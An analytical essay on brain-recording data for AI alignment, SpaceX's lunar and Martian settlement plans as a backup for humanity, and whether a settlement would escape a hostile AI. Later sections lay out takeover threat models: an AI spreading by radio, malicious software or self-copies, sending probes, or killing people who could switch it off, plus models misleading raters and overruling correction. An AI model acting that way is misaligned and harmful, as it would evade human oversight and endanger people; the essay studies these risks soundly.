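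Using both ratings and brain recordings should help, because a bad answer would have to pass two checks. Suppose raters miss 10% of bad answers and the decoder misses 20%. If these failures were independent, only 2% of bad answers would pass both. But they are not independent when the model has misled the reader, because someone who believes a false answer rates it highly and also has the brain activity of a satisfied reader. Brain data can reveal doubts that people don't express, but not flaws that nobody has noticed. This limitation matters because the most dangerous systems would be the ones whose work people are least able to check.

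Reading the brain's reward signals directly might even be worse than asking people for a rating, because a rating gives them a chance to reflect and perhaps decide that an answer they enjoyed was bad for them. A model trained on immediate pleasure would learn to produce whatever people find hardest to stop reading. More cautiously, Donoso suggests using the recording to estimate how confident people are and giving confident ratings more weight. This would still rely on people's considered judgement, but people who have been thoroughly fooled are also confident, so their mistaken ratings would get more weight too.

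Another of Long's readers worried about the opposite case, in which the decoder works well. In some theoretical designs, an AI accepts correction because it is unsure what people want. If it could accurately predict what they want, it would lose that reason. This might do no harm if the predictions were right, but an AI that trusted a faulty decoder might overrule the person reporting the fault.

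### Whether the brain contains values to read

In the research that Donoso summarises, one brain region seems to put different goods on a common scale. This gives some support to the idea that values are stored in the brain like a list, which a good enough scanner could read. But the regions involved in value also respond differently depending on the person's bodily state and how much self-control they are exerting, so a scanner measures how much somebody wants something at that moment. A belief that punishments should be fair, or a promise to a friend, may exist only as a tendency to reason in a certain way when the question comes up. Two people may also arrive through argument at a value that neither held before.

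According to Long, brain data might be useful even if nobody could read values from it directly, because, like any other evidence, it would make some explanations of a person's behaviour less likely. One of his readers added that an AI trained to imitate people might learn from the raw signals without anyone identifying which ones represent values. Both answers are fair, but they weaken the original case for brain recordings. If recordings are only one more source of evidence, they have to be compared with interviews, better rating scales and long written explanations, which are all much cheaper.

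### The same data could make AI more capable

Donoso argues that brain data might help AI systems reason and plan, and might eventually open a path to AGI and beyond. That would benefit the company collecting the data, but it weakens the case for the method as a way to reduce AI risk. The workshop's participants were unsure whether neurotechnology would do more for alignment or for AI's general abilities, and *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* suggests that a method that mainly increases abilities should perhaps not count as alignment work. Secrecy might keep the recordings from developers who would use them only to build stronger systems, but it would be hard to maintain if commercial investors had paid for the recordings.

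Bain and McCay (2024) see a possible benefit in using brain data to build AI. They are concerned that a few organisations hold the power to create AI systems, partly because smaller ones struggle with the cost of building today's large neural networks from scratch. Better brain sensors would produce more data, which neuroscientists could use to work out how the brain organises its neurons to think. AI researchers might then borrow the design and no longer depend on the largest companies. Bain and McCay call this the "neural democratisation" of AI. In July 2026, Bain, McCay and Avinash Singh took the idea to an Australian AI safety conference, and *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill* invited readers to discuss how it relates to safety.

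Having more developers should help if the main danger is that one company or government uses AI to seize power, but it makes matters worse if the main danger is that somebody builds an AI nobody can control. For example, if each developer able to build such a system had an independent 1% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 5% with five developers and 63% with a hundred. Brain-inspired AI that did not need large data centres would also be harder to pause.

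## SpaceX: a settlement on Mars or the Moon as a backup

People hope that brain interfaces will help prevent a catastrophe, and a settlement in space is meant as a backup if prevention fails. Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 with such a settlement in mind, although most of the company's revenue now comes from Starlink, its satellite internet service. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in 2026, it had to explain its plans and reasons in a prospectus.

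### What SpaceX tells investors

SpaceX argues in the prospectus that living on a single planet exposes humanity to existential threats that are "unpredictable and uncontrollable on a planetary scale". It says a second world would provide "species-level redundancy", meaning that humanity could survive the loss of one world. The only catastrophe named in the passage is the one that killed the dinosaurs. SpaceX also gives AI as a reason for urgency, but mainly because AI needs more electricity than Earth can easily supply.

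The basic logic is sound, because if two populations face independent dangers, losing both is less likely than losing one. But the argument leaves out how large the dangers are, how many of them would strike both worlds, and whether the second population could survive without the first.

SpaceX has been more cautious with investors, warning them that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never pay for themselves, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). US law requires companies to disclose such risks, and disclosure protects them from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that anyone at SpaceX privately doubts the plan.

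The board has also tied Musk's pay to Mars. In January 2026 it granted him a billion restricted shares in 15 equal tranches, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). Each tranche has its own target for the company's market value, the highest being $7.5 trillion, and also requires a "permanent human colony on Mars with at least 1 million inhabitants". Musk receives a tranche only if SpaceX meets both conditions and he still works there when the board certifies that it has, according to Ervine's *Proposed SpaceX IPO Makes 'Moonshot' Literal* (2026). Gioino's *Elon Musk will get a billion shares of SpaceX* (2026) valued the whole award at $165 billion at the June share price.

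As an incentive to reduce existential risk, the award has two gaps. It has no time limit, although a backup is useful only if it is ready before the catastrophe. The milestone, as Gioino quotes it, requires a permanent colony with a certain number of inhabitants, but does not require that they be able to live without Earth. Musk would earn his shares even if the million colonists depended on cargo ships and would die soon after the people on Earth did. He also has some of the benefit already, because he can vote the restricted shares before he earns them. At ten votes each, the billion shares carry about 16% of all votes, though he would control the company without them.

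### The Moon first

On 8 February 2026, a few weeks after the award, Musk announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon. He thought SpaceX could do this in under ten years, whereas a city on Mars would take 20 or more. Ships can leave for Mars only about every 26 months, when the planets line up, and the journey takes around six months. They can leave for the Moon about every ten days and arrive within days. If a pump or a greenhouse fails on the Moon, engineers can send a better one the same month. Musk still wanted to start on a Mars city within five to seven years, but he said that securing the future of civilisation came first and that the Moon was faster.

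The Moon also suits SpaceX's newer business, AI. The company bought Musk's AI firm, xAI, early in 2026, and it estimates that AI makes up $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion market it hopes to serve. SpaceX plans lunar factories that would build AI satellites from local material and launch them with a mass driver, a track that accelerates cargo into space. It also describes the Moon as a "stepping stone" to Mars and a place to test closed habitats. A Moon city would not count towards Musk's billion-share award, but Ervine notes that he holds a second award, of 300 million shares, which depends partly on 100 terawatts of data centres in space, and lunar factories would help him earn it.

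Somebody is more likely to pay for a Moon city if there is a business reason for it, but that reason may also make the city a worse backup. SpaceX expects to make most of each satellite's mass on the Moon and ship the chips and other light parts from Earth. This is sensible because chips weigh little and are extremely hard to make. But a settlement that depends on trade specializes in what it does best and imports the rest, so it struggles when trade stops.

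### Starship in late 2026

SpaceX's plans for both destinations depend on Starship, a rocket with a booster called Super Heavy and an upper stage called Ship, which carries the cargo or crew. The current version should lift 100 tonnes to Earth orbit, with both stages returning for reuse. SpaceX wants to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99%, from a historical average of $18,500 per kilogram to $185 or less.

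The Starship programme advanced quickly in 2026. KIOS's *SpaceX launches its biggest, most beefed-up Starship yet on a test flight* (2026) describes the new version's first flight in May, which went halfway around the world without entering orbit and had engine trouble on both stages. On 28 September, Flight 14 became the first Starship flight to reach orbit and released 26 working Starlink satellites. But an engine shut down early, and SpaceX ended the planned ten-hour mission after about three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX fires Booster 22 as Starship Flight 15 nears* (2026).

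Flight 15 went better. Space.com's *Relive Starship's historic Flight 15 with our best photos from launch* reports that the Ship circled the Earth 14 times on 13 and 14 November before the launch tower caught it with a pair of mechanical arms. SpaceX had caught boosters before but never an upper stage. This time the booster diverted offshore and self-destructed, so SpaceX has yet to recover both stages from one flight.

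A Starship bound for the surface of the Moon or Mars must first refill its tanks in orbit from other Starships. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) notes that SpaceX has not yet demonstrated this with the very cold propellants Starship uses. NASA plans to practise docking astronauts' capsules with lunar landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land a crew on the Moon in 2028, using either Starship or a lander from Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin. Gioino reports that SpaceX is targeting uncrewed cargo flights to Mars as early as 2028, but that the prospectus gives no date for sending people. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave SpaceX less than a 20% chance of sending anyone to Mars by 2030.

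Building a city on Mars would take far more flights than landing a crew. Musk has long said that a self-sustaining city there needs about a million people and a million tonnes of cargo. If each Starship carries either 100 people or 100 tonnes, that is 20,000 landings. Nobody knows yet how many tanker flights each Mars ship will need. If each needs ten, the total would be 220,000 launches.

Scientific American calculates that SpaceX's schedule would require a Starship launch every four and a half hours before the end of the decade, or about 1,950 a year. At that rate, 220,000 launches would take 113 years. SpaceX hopes eventually to lift a million tonnes to orbit annually, which means 10,000 launches a year at 100 tonnes each. If all of them served Mars, the 220,000 launches would take 22 years, but SpaceX wants that capacity for AI satellites. Bigger rockets and children born on Mars would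 shorten the time needed. Still, Musk's "20 or more" years looks like a best case, counted from when the rockets are already flying thousands of times a year.

### Why self-sufficiency decides the case

Musk accepts that a colony must be able to survive after supply ships stop coming. He has compared a nearly independent colony to sailors on a long voyage who have everything except vitamin C, and who seem well supplied for months before they die. If a settlement makes 99% of what it needs but can't make the seals for its airlocks, it may fail almost as surely as one that makes half, though later.

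The exception is a catastrophe that kills people but leaves the planet usable. After a pandemic that killed everyone on Earth, settlers with ten years of supplies could wait until the danger had passed and then return to breathable air, farmland and full warehouses. They would need a working ship, enough propellant and the ability to land without help from the ground. A few hundred people might manage that long before a city could support itself. But a base designed for return would be a different project from a city of a million, and it would compete directly with sealed shelters on Earth.

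For catastrophes that ruin Earth for centuries, the settlement has to be fully independent. How many people that takes depends on what one counts.

In *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet* (2020), Jean-Marc Salotti, an engineer in Bordeaux, estimated how long each task needed to survive on Mars would take and compared the total with the time the settlers have. Larger groups do better because they share some of the work. For example, the same crew can look after the air supply for ten people or a hundred. He concluded that 110 settlers could be enough.

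A simplified version of his model shows how much the smallest workable group depends on the list of tasks. Let *F* be the hours of shared work needed each year regardless of population, *v* the yearly hours of work that each extra person adds, such as growing that person's food, and *H* the hours each person can work in a year. A group of *n* people can do all the necessary work if *F*/*n* + *v* is no greater than *H*, so the smallest workable group is *F* / (*H* − *v*). With invented figures of 110,000 hours for *F*, 2,000 for *v* and 3,000 for *H*, that is 110 people. If the list had left out an industry that employs 5,000 people full-time, or ten million hours a year, including it would raise the minimum to 10,110.

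Other estimates of the minimum population use different criteria. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew for a multi-generational space travel towards Proxima Centauri b*, estimated how many people would be needed to avoid harmful inbreeding on a voyage lasting thousands of years. The anthropologist Cameron Smith (2014) made a similar estimate in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging*, but allowed for disasters along the way. In a 2010 blog post, the novelist Charles Stross guessed how many people it takes to keep present-day technology running, including all the specialists and suppliers.

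| Estimate | People | What the number has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Genetic variety, with strict rules about who has children with whom |
| Salotti | 110 | Enough working hours for the tasks of survival |
| Smith | 14,000 to 44,000 | Genetic variety, with a margin for disasters |
| Musk | 1 million | A city that survives if the ships stop coming |
| Stross | 100 million to 1 billion | The whole of today's technology |

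These figures conflict less than they seem to. A settlement has to meet every requirement at once, so the requirement that needs the most people sets its minimum population. That is probably industry rather than genetic variety, since settlers could bring frozen sperm and embryos from thousands of donors. Stross's figure may be too high for a colony, which could do without fashion, film studios and many models of car. But Martian settlers could not go back very far to simpler technology, as a village on Earth can with horses and wood fires, because they would need working machinery to breathe.

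### What nobody yet knows how to do

Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, set out to write an enthusiastic guide to living in space, but their research changed their minds. In *A City on Mars* (2023), they argue that settlements are much further off than advocates think. They worry less about rockets than about biology, ecology and law, on which space agencies and companies have spent far less.

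There is no evidence on whether a pregnancy or a childhood would go normally on Mars, where gravity is 38% of Earth's. Nobody has conceived, carried or given birth to a child in space, and the animal studies are few and small. Astronauts lose bone and muscle in orbit, but they are healthy adults who stay for months and then go home. The longest anybody has lived in partial gravity is about three days, on the Moon in 1972.

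Researchers could learn a good deal by breeding mice in an orbiting centrifuge that reproduces Martian gravity, which would take a few years and relatively little money. Finding out whether children born on Mars can grow up and have healthy children of their own would take 40 or 50 years, and better rockets would not shorten the wait. Until then, a self-sufficient settlement would be an experiment on children who had not agreed to it.

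Closed life support has a longer record. Biosphere 2 ran short of oxygen, but smaller projects later did better. In 2017 and 2018, groups of four volunteers took turns living in Lunar Palace 1, a sealed laboratory in Beijing, for a total of 370 days, and the organisers reported recycling about 98% of the material inside. This is progress, though the laboratory housed only four people at a time and used outside electricity.

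The missing 2% matters at the scale of a city. A person uses roughly five kilograms of food, drinking water and oxygen a day, so a 2% loss is about 36 kilograms a year per person, or over 36,000 tonnes for a million people. Martian ice and air could replace most of that, but the settlement would need mines, pumps and chemical plants, which wear out. Martian soil also contains perchlorates, salts that are toxic to people, and farmers would have to remove them before growing food in it.

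Life support therefore depends on industry, which would be hard to reproduce on Mars. According to its prospectus, SpaceX makes about 80% of Starship itself, which is unusual for a rocket company. The other 20% comes from suppliers, who have suppliers of their own. A Martian city would have to make that 20% as well, along with the machine tools, the lubricants and the medicines for the people who operate the machines. SpaceX plans to build an enormous chip factory with Tesla and Intel, but it still expects to buy much of its computing hardware from others.

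Robots might reduce the number of people a settlement needs. Gioino mentions Tesla's Optimus robots as possible cargo for the first flights. A thousand people with machines that could run mines and factories might do the work of a million, which is the best reason to think Musk's figure is too high. But signals from Earth take up to about 20 minutes to arrive, so robots that could build and repair a whole industrial economy would need very advanced AI. Humanity would have to survive the arrival of that AI before the settlement could protect it.

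The Weinersmiths recommend an approach to settlement they call "wait-and-go-big", which means spending decades on research into reproduction and closed ecosystems and then moving a large population quickly. An advocate might answer that a small, dependent base is the best place to do that research, as SpaceX proposes for the Moon. Both sides agree that the first base would not be a backup, but they disagree about whether building it now would bring a real one closer.

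### How much risk a settlement could remove

Suppose that a settlement exists and consider the chance that humanity dies out anyway. This can happen in two ways. A common-cause risk, one that would destroy Earth and the settlement together, may strike. Or something may destroy Earth alone, after which the settlement fails too. The total risk is:

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *e* × *m*

Here *q* is the common-cause risk, *e* is the risk of losing Earth alone, and *m* is the chance that the settlement then fails. For a base that depends on supplies from Earth, *m* is close to 1.

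Suppose *q* is 10% and *e* is 6%. If the settlement is certain to fail, the total risk is 10% + 90% × 6%, or 15.4%, the same as with no settlement. If it survives half the time, the total is 12.7%. If it never fails, the total is still 10%, nearly two-thirds of the original risk, because a settlement cannot reduce the common-cause risk.

Those two inputs roughly match the best-known estimates, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published in *The Precipice* (2020). He gave his personal probability that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years and warned that his figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

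| Danger | Ord's estimate | Per cent | Would an independent settlement help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Exploding star | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 | Probably not, as it could reach both worlds |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | Yes, unless the war spread to it |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | Yes |
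| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | Yes |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | 3.3 | Yes, if nobody carried the disease there |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | 10 | Doubtful |
| Dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 | 3.3 | Unknown |
| Other human-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 2 | Some of them |

The prospectus's example, asteroid impacts, is one of the weakest available. If Ord is right, a perfect settlement would reduce the risk from asteroids by 0.0001 percentage points over a century. A large impact is certain eventually, but the timescale is too long to make a settlement urgent.

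The rows marked "yes" add up to about 3.7%, and engineered pandemics account for nine-tenths of that. The other risks a settlement clearly addresses, from supervolcanoes to nuclear war, total about 0.3%. Reaching 6% requires assuming that a settlement would also survive nearly half of the unforeseen and miscellaneous dangers. That is a fair guess about dangers nobody can describe, but some of them, such as a worldwide tyranny, might well reach a colony that one company had built and governed. The 10% for *q* is Ord's full estimate for AI, on the assumption that distance would give no protection against it.

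The case for a settlement therefore depends heavily on how likely an engineered pathogen is to cause extinction, and people who study that risk disagree. In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median biosecurity expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at about 1%. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, put it at about 0.01%. Ord's estimate is higher partly because he also counted collapses that leave survivors. But if the superforecasters are right, there is very little for a settlement to protect people from apart from AI and unknown risks.

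In a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, while some developments had raised the risks from pandemics and AI and others had lowered them. The climate and nuclear revisions hardly affect the case for a settlement. If the nuclear risk had tripled and the climate risk had vanished, the 3.7% would become 3.8%. A change in the pandemic estimate would affect the case far more.

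Timing also reduces the benefit. If a settlement became independent in 2070, halfway through Ord's century, and the risks were spread evenly over time, it would come too late for half of the catastrophes. If it survived half of the rest, *m* would be 75% for the century, and the total risk would fall from 15.4% to about 14.1%. If there were also only a one-in-ten chance of having such a settlement by 2070, *m* would be 97.5% and the total risk would fall by about 0.14 percentage points.

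That gain is still larger than Ord's entire estimate for nuclear war, so an advocate can reasonably say that settlement is worth something even if it is unlikely to succeed. But the Weinersmiths fear that a race for the few good sites on the Moon could start a conflict between nuclear powers. If the race raised *e* by just 0.15 percentage points, it would cancel the gain.

### Whether the Moon would do as well

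The Moon is as safe as Mars from a volcanic winter or an asteroid strike on Earth, but a settlement there would find it harder to become independent of Earth. Living things are made largely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Mars has a lot of ice and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide with a little nitrogen. The Moon has plenty of oxygen locked in its rocks and some ice in dark craters near the poles, but very little carbon or nitrogen, so a growing city would have to import much of the material for its crops and people. Most of the lunar surface also has nights two weeks long, which makes solar power less practical. Lunar gravity is less than half that of Mars, so the doubts about pregnancy and childhood are greater.

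The Moon looks better than Mars as a place to wait for Earth to recover. It is only a few days from Earth, and cheap, frequent cargo flights could build up decades of supplies. Fuel for the return trip is a complication, though. Settlers on Mars could make Starship's methane fuel from local ice and the carbon in the air, while a lunar base would have to store enough methane from Earth, kept very cold, for as long as it might need to wait.

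The Moon's nearness makes it a weaker backup against the dangers that matter most in Ord's list. Countries at war on Earth might attack a lunar base much more easily than anything on Mars. An engineered disease with a two-week incubation period could reach the Moon in passengers who still felt well. On a trip to Mars, the same passengers would fall ill months before arriving, and the settlers could refuse to let the ship land. A lunar base could get similar protection by isolating every new arrival for six months, but it would then lose much of the quick traffic that made Musk choose the Moon.

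## Whether a settlement in space would be out of an AI's reach

AI is the largest danger on Ord's list, and the estimates above were based on the assumption that a settlement would give no protection against it. Musk has sometimes claimed that it would. Newser's *Elon Musk Is Quite Frightened of the Robots Taking Over* summarises a 2017 *Vanity Fair* article by Maureen Dowd, who reported that he wanted to settle other planets partly to have a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on humanity. He had already known the main objection to this idea for five years.

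### What Hassabis told Musk

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, met Musk at a conference in 2012 and then visited him at SpaceX's factory. Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), gives the fullest account of the visit in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, which quotes Hassabis. Musk explained that a Mars colony might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to that list of threats, because superintelligent machines might surpass people and even decide to dispose of them. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right and invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor its work.

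In this account Hassabis names a new danger but does not say that it would reach Mars. He does say so in other versions. In a *New York Times* history of OpenAI, quoted by Gizmodo Australia, he replied that the plan would fail if superintelligent machines followed the settlers to Mars and killed them. In the investor Peter Thiel's version, in UnHerd (2025), he said, "Well, you know my AI will be able to follow you to Mars." Musk falls silent in all the accounts, so the gist is probably right, but the exact words are uncertain.

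Thiel told the story in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, in which he also said that Musk stopped believing in Mars in 2024. In the longer quotations in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn’t Understand His Own Robot Revolution*, Thiel says he told Musk over dinner that he wanted to leave the country if Donald Trump lost the election, and Musk answered that there was nowhere to go. About two hours later, Thiel concluded that Musk had given up on Mars as a political project, a place to build an alternative society, though not as a technical one. In Thiel's words, Musk had come to believe that "the socialist U.S. government, the woke A.I." would follow the settlers. UnHerd reported that Musk had abandoned his vision of colonising the planet, which is a broader claim than these quotations support.

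Thiel inferred from one remark that Musk had changed his mind, and the fear he described was of political control rather than extinction. UnHerd traces the change to the conversation with Hassabis twelve years earlier. In between, Musk had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the danger of AI. In March 2023 he told Isaacson that "getting to Mars is now far more pressing", and speculated about how long people had to build a sustainable colony before AI destroyed civilisation on Earth. He still defended Mars as a backup in May 2025, when he told Fox News that colonising it was essential in case something terrible happened to Earth.

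### What Musk says now

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the objection with Musk again, asking why a rogue Grok, Musk's chatbot, would not follow the settlers to Mars, since it would be on the ship with them. Musk replied that he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he was worried about. "The important thing is consciousness," he said. He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and human intelligence to eventually make up less than 1% of the total. Patel asked whether SpaceX's mission was to have AI carry on from Mars even if something happened to the humans. Musk said yes, but that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people to be "along for the ride".

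On that view, a Mars inhabited only by machines would be a partial success, though it would be a complete failure for anyone trying to prevent human extinction. Musk once argued against this view. Isaacson describes a debate at Musk's 2013 birthday party, where Google's Larry Page asked why consciousness in a machine would be less valuable than in a person. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light that nobody should let go out. He still wants people to survive, but his standard for success is now much closer to Page's view.

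He has also stopped expecting people to stay in control. In an October 2026 interview, published in translation by the Chinese business site Huxiu, he told Isaacson that AI still threatened human survival. He again compared people to chimpanzees, this time in a nature reserve with a superintelligence watching from a distance. In July he had told The Economist that he could go from "exhilaration to terror" about AI in a single day, and that he had decided to look on the bright side for now.

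Musk's hope depends on the AI's values. He told Patel that an AI built to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops, because people are more interesting than rocks. Patel objected that whatever an AI could turn people into might be even more interesting. Musk answered that by killing everyone, the AI would gain only a tiny number of extra, identical robots and lose all the information humanity contains. The blogger Zvi points out in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that an AI that valued variety could make its robots different from each other. Even if Musk is right, his argument gives people no reason to move to Mars, because an AI that found humanity interesting would spare people on Earth too.

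In December 2026, Musk again said he feared that a superintelligence "goes rogue and destroys us all, or almost all of us", according to Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge*. He proposed storing copies of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. Infobae's *Elon Musk propone guardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) reports that the records might be engraved by laser on stone, and that SpaceX has no date, budget or mission for the project. Such an archive could help survivors rebuild only if they could reach it, and people on Earth who had forgotten how to build rockets could not.

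### Why distance gives little protection

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls the risk from unaligned AI "almost completely correlated" across planets, meaning that if it destroys one, it will probably destroy them all. If two worlds each faced an independent 10% chance of destruction, the chance of losing both would be 1%. If any AI that destroyed one would also destroy the other, the chance of losing both would be 10%, the same as the chance of losing a single world.

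Radio is the fastest way for an AI to reach a settlement. A signal reaches Mars in minutes and can carry persuasive messages, malicious software or, given enough time and a large enough computer at the other end, a copy of the AI. The settlement would also have imported its computers and programs from Earth, and these might already contain the AI or a weakness it could exploit.

An AI that had defeated humanity could also send machines, since it would have captured the world's rocket factories or be able to build its own. A probe needs no air, food or return journey, so it is much easier to send than a colony. The settlement would be fragile, because damage to its air or power supply could kill everyone. A ship would take months to arrive, so the settlers might see it coming, but that would help only if they had weapons that worked against an opponent that had already beaten everyone on Earth.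 If the settlement still needed supplies from Earth, the AI could destroy it just by stopping the ships.

Even some supporters of space settlement accept that it would offer little protection against AI. In Arbital's *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony*, an online debate, one participant argued that a colony would help against many risks but would be "about as useful as a warm scarf" against AI. Another said they had heard no significant disagreement on that point. These are only a few comments from one community, but some came from supporters of settlement, who had a reason to disagree.

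### Cutting the links

A signal does no harm unless somebody receives it, and malicious software needs a computer that will run it. Some settlers might leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or specifically to preserve humanity, and refuse all contact. If nine out of ten settlements stayed connected and fell, the tenth could still keep humanity alive. Much of the correlation Ord describes would depend on what settlers chose to do, which makes isolation a serious objection to his claim.

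Settlers who wanted to escape a hostile AI by cutting off contact with Earth would have to do it before they knew there was any danger. The AI might behave well until it was ready to act, so a settlement that waited for alarming news could already have been compromised. Radio silence would also be hard to enforce. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century could not stop everyone from listening to foreign broadcasts, and a superintelligence could offer better reasons to listen, such as a cure for a disease that was killing the settlers' children. Settlers who kept the silence would give up medical advice, scientific news and genuine warnings from Earth.

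The settlement would also need to stop importing software and the machines that run it. Its original equipment would still have come from Earth, so the settlers would have to be certain that it had not been compromised or replace it with their own, which would require making chips. Musk told Patel that China had been unable to replicate the machines of ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints the most advanced chips, although he expected China to make compelling chips within three or four years. A Martian city could manage with much simpler chips, since equipment such as air pumps does not need the latest processors. But it would have to make all of its own chips, and build the rest of its industry, before it could safely stop these imports.

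The settlers might build their own superintelligence to keep the hostile one out. They would have to solve alignment to trust it, and if they could do that before breaking contact with Earth, people on Earth could use the solution too. The settlers might instead avoid advanced AI altogether, but then they would need far more people to run their industry.

By Musk's own forecasts, a Mars settlement would not have time to become self-sufficient before AI surpasses human intelligence. At a Y Combinator event, he said he hoped SpaceX could deliver everything Mars needs to be self-sufficient within about 30 years, according to Minval Politika, an Azerbaijani news site. He also expects AI to exceed all human intelligence in five or six years. If both forecasts are right, the settlement would be at its most dependent on imports when AI reaches that level, and would need them for more than 20 years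 afterward.

### Catastrophes a settlement could survive

Some AI catastrophes would not involve an AI that tries to spread. People might use AI to design a pathogen or fight a nuclear war, or an accident might disable systems that billions of people depend on for food and power. In these cases, distance would protect a settlement about as much as it would from any other disaster on Earth.

| Catastrophe | Independent settlement in contact with Earth | Independent and isolated settlement |
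|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted war or pandemic confined to Earth | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| AI accident that ruins Earth's industry | Survives, unless it runs the same faulty software | Probably survives |
| Hostile AI that spreads through networks only | Probably lost | May survive |
| Hostile AI that expands into space | Lost | Lost if the AI comes for it |

Isolation helps most in the third case, but that case may be the least likely, because an AI that could kill everyone on Earth could probably also build spacecraft.

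In the last case, the outcome depends on what the AI wants. If it wants as much matter and energy as it can get, it will eventually reach Mars, and the settlement gains only time. If its aims are limited, it might ignore a few thousand people on another planet, but it might also ignore as many on a remote island. Mars is safer only if the AI has a reason to kill everyone on Earth that does not apply to people elsewhere. For example, it might kill people because they could switch it off, and see no such threat in a silent colony. But a colony able to make its own computers could one day build a rival AI, which would give the first AI a reason to attack it.

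The settlement considered earlier was assumed to have a one-in-ten chance of being independent by 2070 and an even chance of surviving after that. If a fifth of Ord's 10% AI risk comes from catastrophes that would kill everyone on Earth but never reach Mars, the settlement would remove 0.05 percentage points of risk in addition to the 0.14 from other dangers. The one-fifth is a guess, and the gain would be smaller if most of the AI risk comes before 2070.

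### AI on the same ships

SpaceX's present plans would connect its settlements more closely to AI. SpaceX bought xAI early in 2026, so one company now makes both Grok and the rockets. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses a biography of Hassabis, finds it strange that Musk, who often said he feared AI controlled by a big corporation, has merged his AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate. In 2023, Musk described the two projects to Isaacson as parallel answers to the same danger. Starship was meant to reach Mars, and his own AI company was meant to make AI safe.

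SpaceX also wants to put much of the world's AI in orbit. Musk argues on Cheeky Pint that a solar panel in orbit produces about five times as much power as one on the ground, because there is no night, cloud or atmosphere to reduce its sunlight, and that it needs no batteries. Fortune (2026) reports that he predicted space would be the most economical place for AI within 36 months, and probably closer to 30. Zvi flatly rejects this and cites a prediction market that gave it a 19% chance.

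The cost of launching the hardware is one reason for doubt. Clubic's *Elon Musk veut créer une "sauvegarde" du savoir humain sur la Lune* cites an estimate by Alexander Wyglinski, a professor of electrical engineering, that sending a tonne to space costs more than $900,000. Musk expects a tonne of satellite to supply about 100 kilowatts, so launching enough satellites to supply a gigawatt would cost at least $9 billion, excluding the cost of the chips. The electronics would also have to withstand radiation and get rid of their heat.

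If the plan works, AI will be established in space long before any self-sufficient settlement, with its own power supply that nobody can cut off by closing a power station. Musk also wants the planned lunar factories to fire AI satellites into deep space at 2.5 kilometres a second. A hostile AI that took control of that equipment would already have most of what it needed to reach Mars.

Robots would bring AI into the settlement. Musk told the Y Combinator audience that humanoid robots would outnumber people by at least five to one, and he told Patel that "most of what colonizes the galaxy will be robots". If Tesla's robots travel on the early cargo flights, they may build and run the air and power systems before anyone arrives. Tesla would still want to send them software updates from Earth.

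Settlers could cut that connection when they landed, but they would still have the robots and the software already in them. Checking that software would be difficult, because engineers cannot determine a neural network's goals by reading its code. Musk told Patel that xAI was still working on tools to trace where an AI's thinking had gone wrong or where it had tried to deceive. Until such tools are reliable, settlers would depend on machines for their air without being able to check those machines' goals.

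## Shelters on Earth compared with a settlement in space

The closest alternative to a Mars settlement as a way to survive a catastrophe is a refuge on Earth, a place built or kept so that some people survive and can rebuild. Underground shelters, submarines, remote islands and sealed living quarters could all serve as refuges. Their main advantage is that Earth after almost any disaster would still be easier to live on than Mars is now.

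After a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, Earth would still have normal gravity, oxygen in the air, liquid water and soil. Survivors could salvage tools, metal and fuel from ruined towns. On Mars people would have to manufacture their air, and a torn wall could kill them within minutes. A group able to make everything it needs on Mars could do the same in a bunker in Arizona for much less money, and could walk outside once conditions improved.

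In the essay *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, Anders Sandberg, who studied existential risk at Oxford, defended Musk against The Economist. The magazine had dismissed Mars as a hedge against extinction because wars and diseases do not kill everybody. Sandberg answered that extinction would be so great a loss that it is rational to spend a few billion dollars to make it less likely. But he accepted that shelters on Earth would cost little compared with Mars and would protect against some of the same threats. He concluded that refuges in space were "not crazy" but might not be the best use of the money. One of his readers went further and said that nothing could make Earth less hospitable than Mars.

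Physical conditions probably favor a shelter on Earth, but they are not the only danger. Whatever caused the disaster, such as an enemy or a lethal organism, could reach a shelter on Earth far more easily than it could reach Mars, and so could a hungry crowd of survivors.
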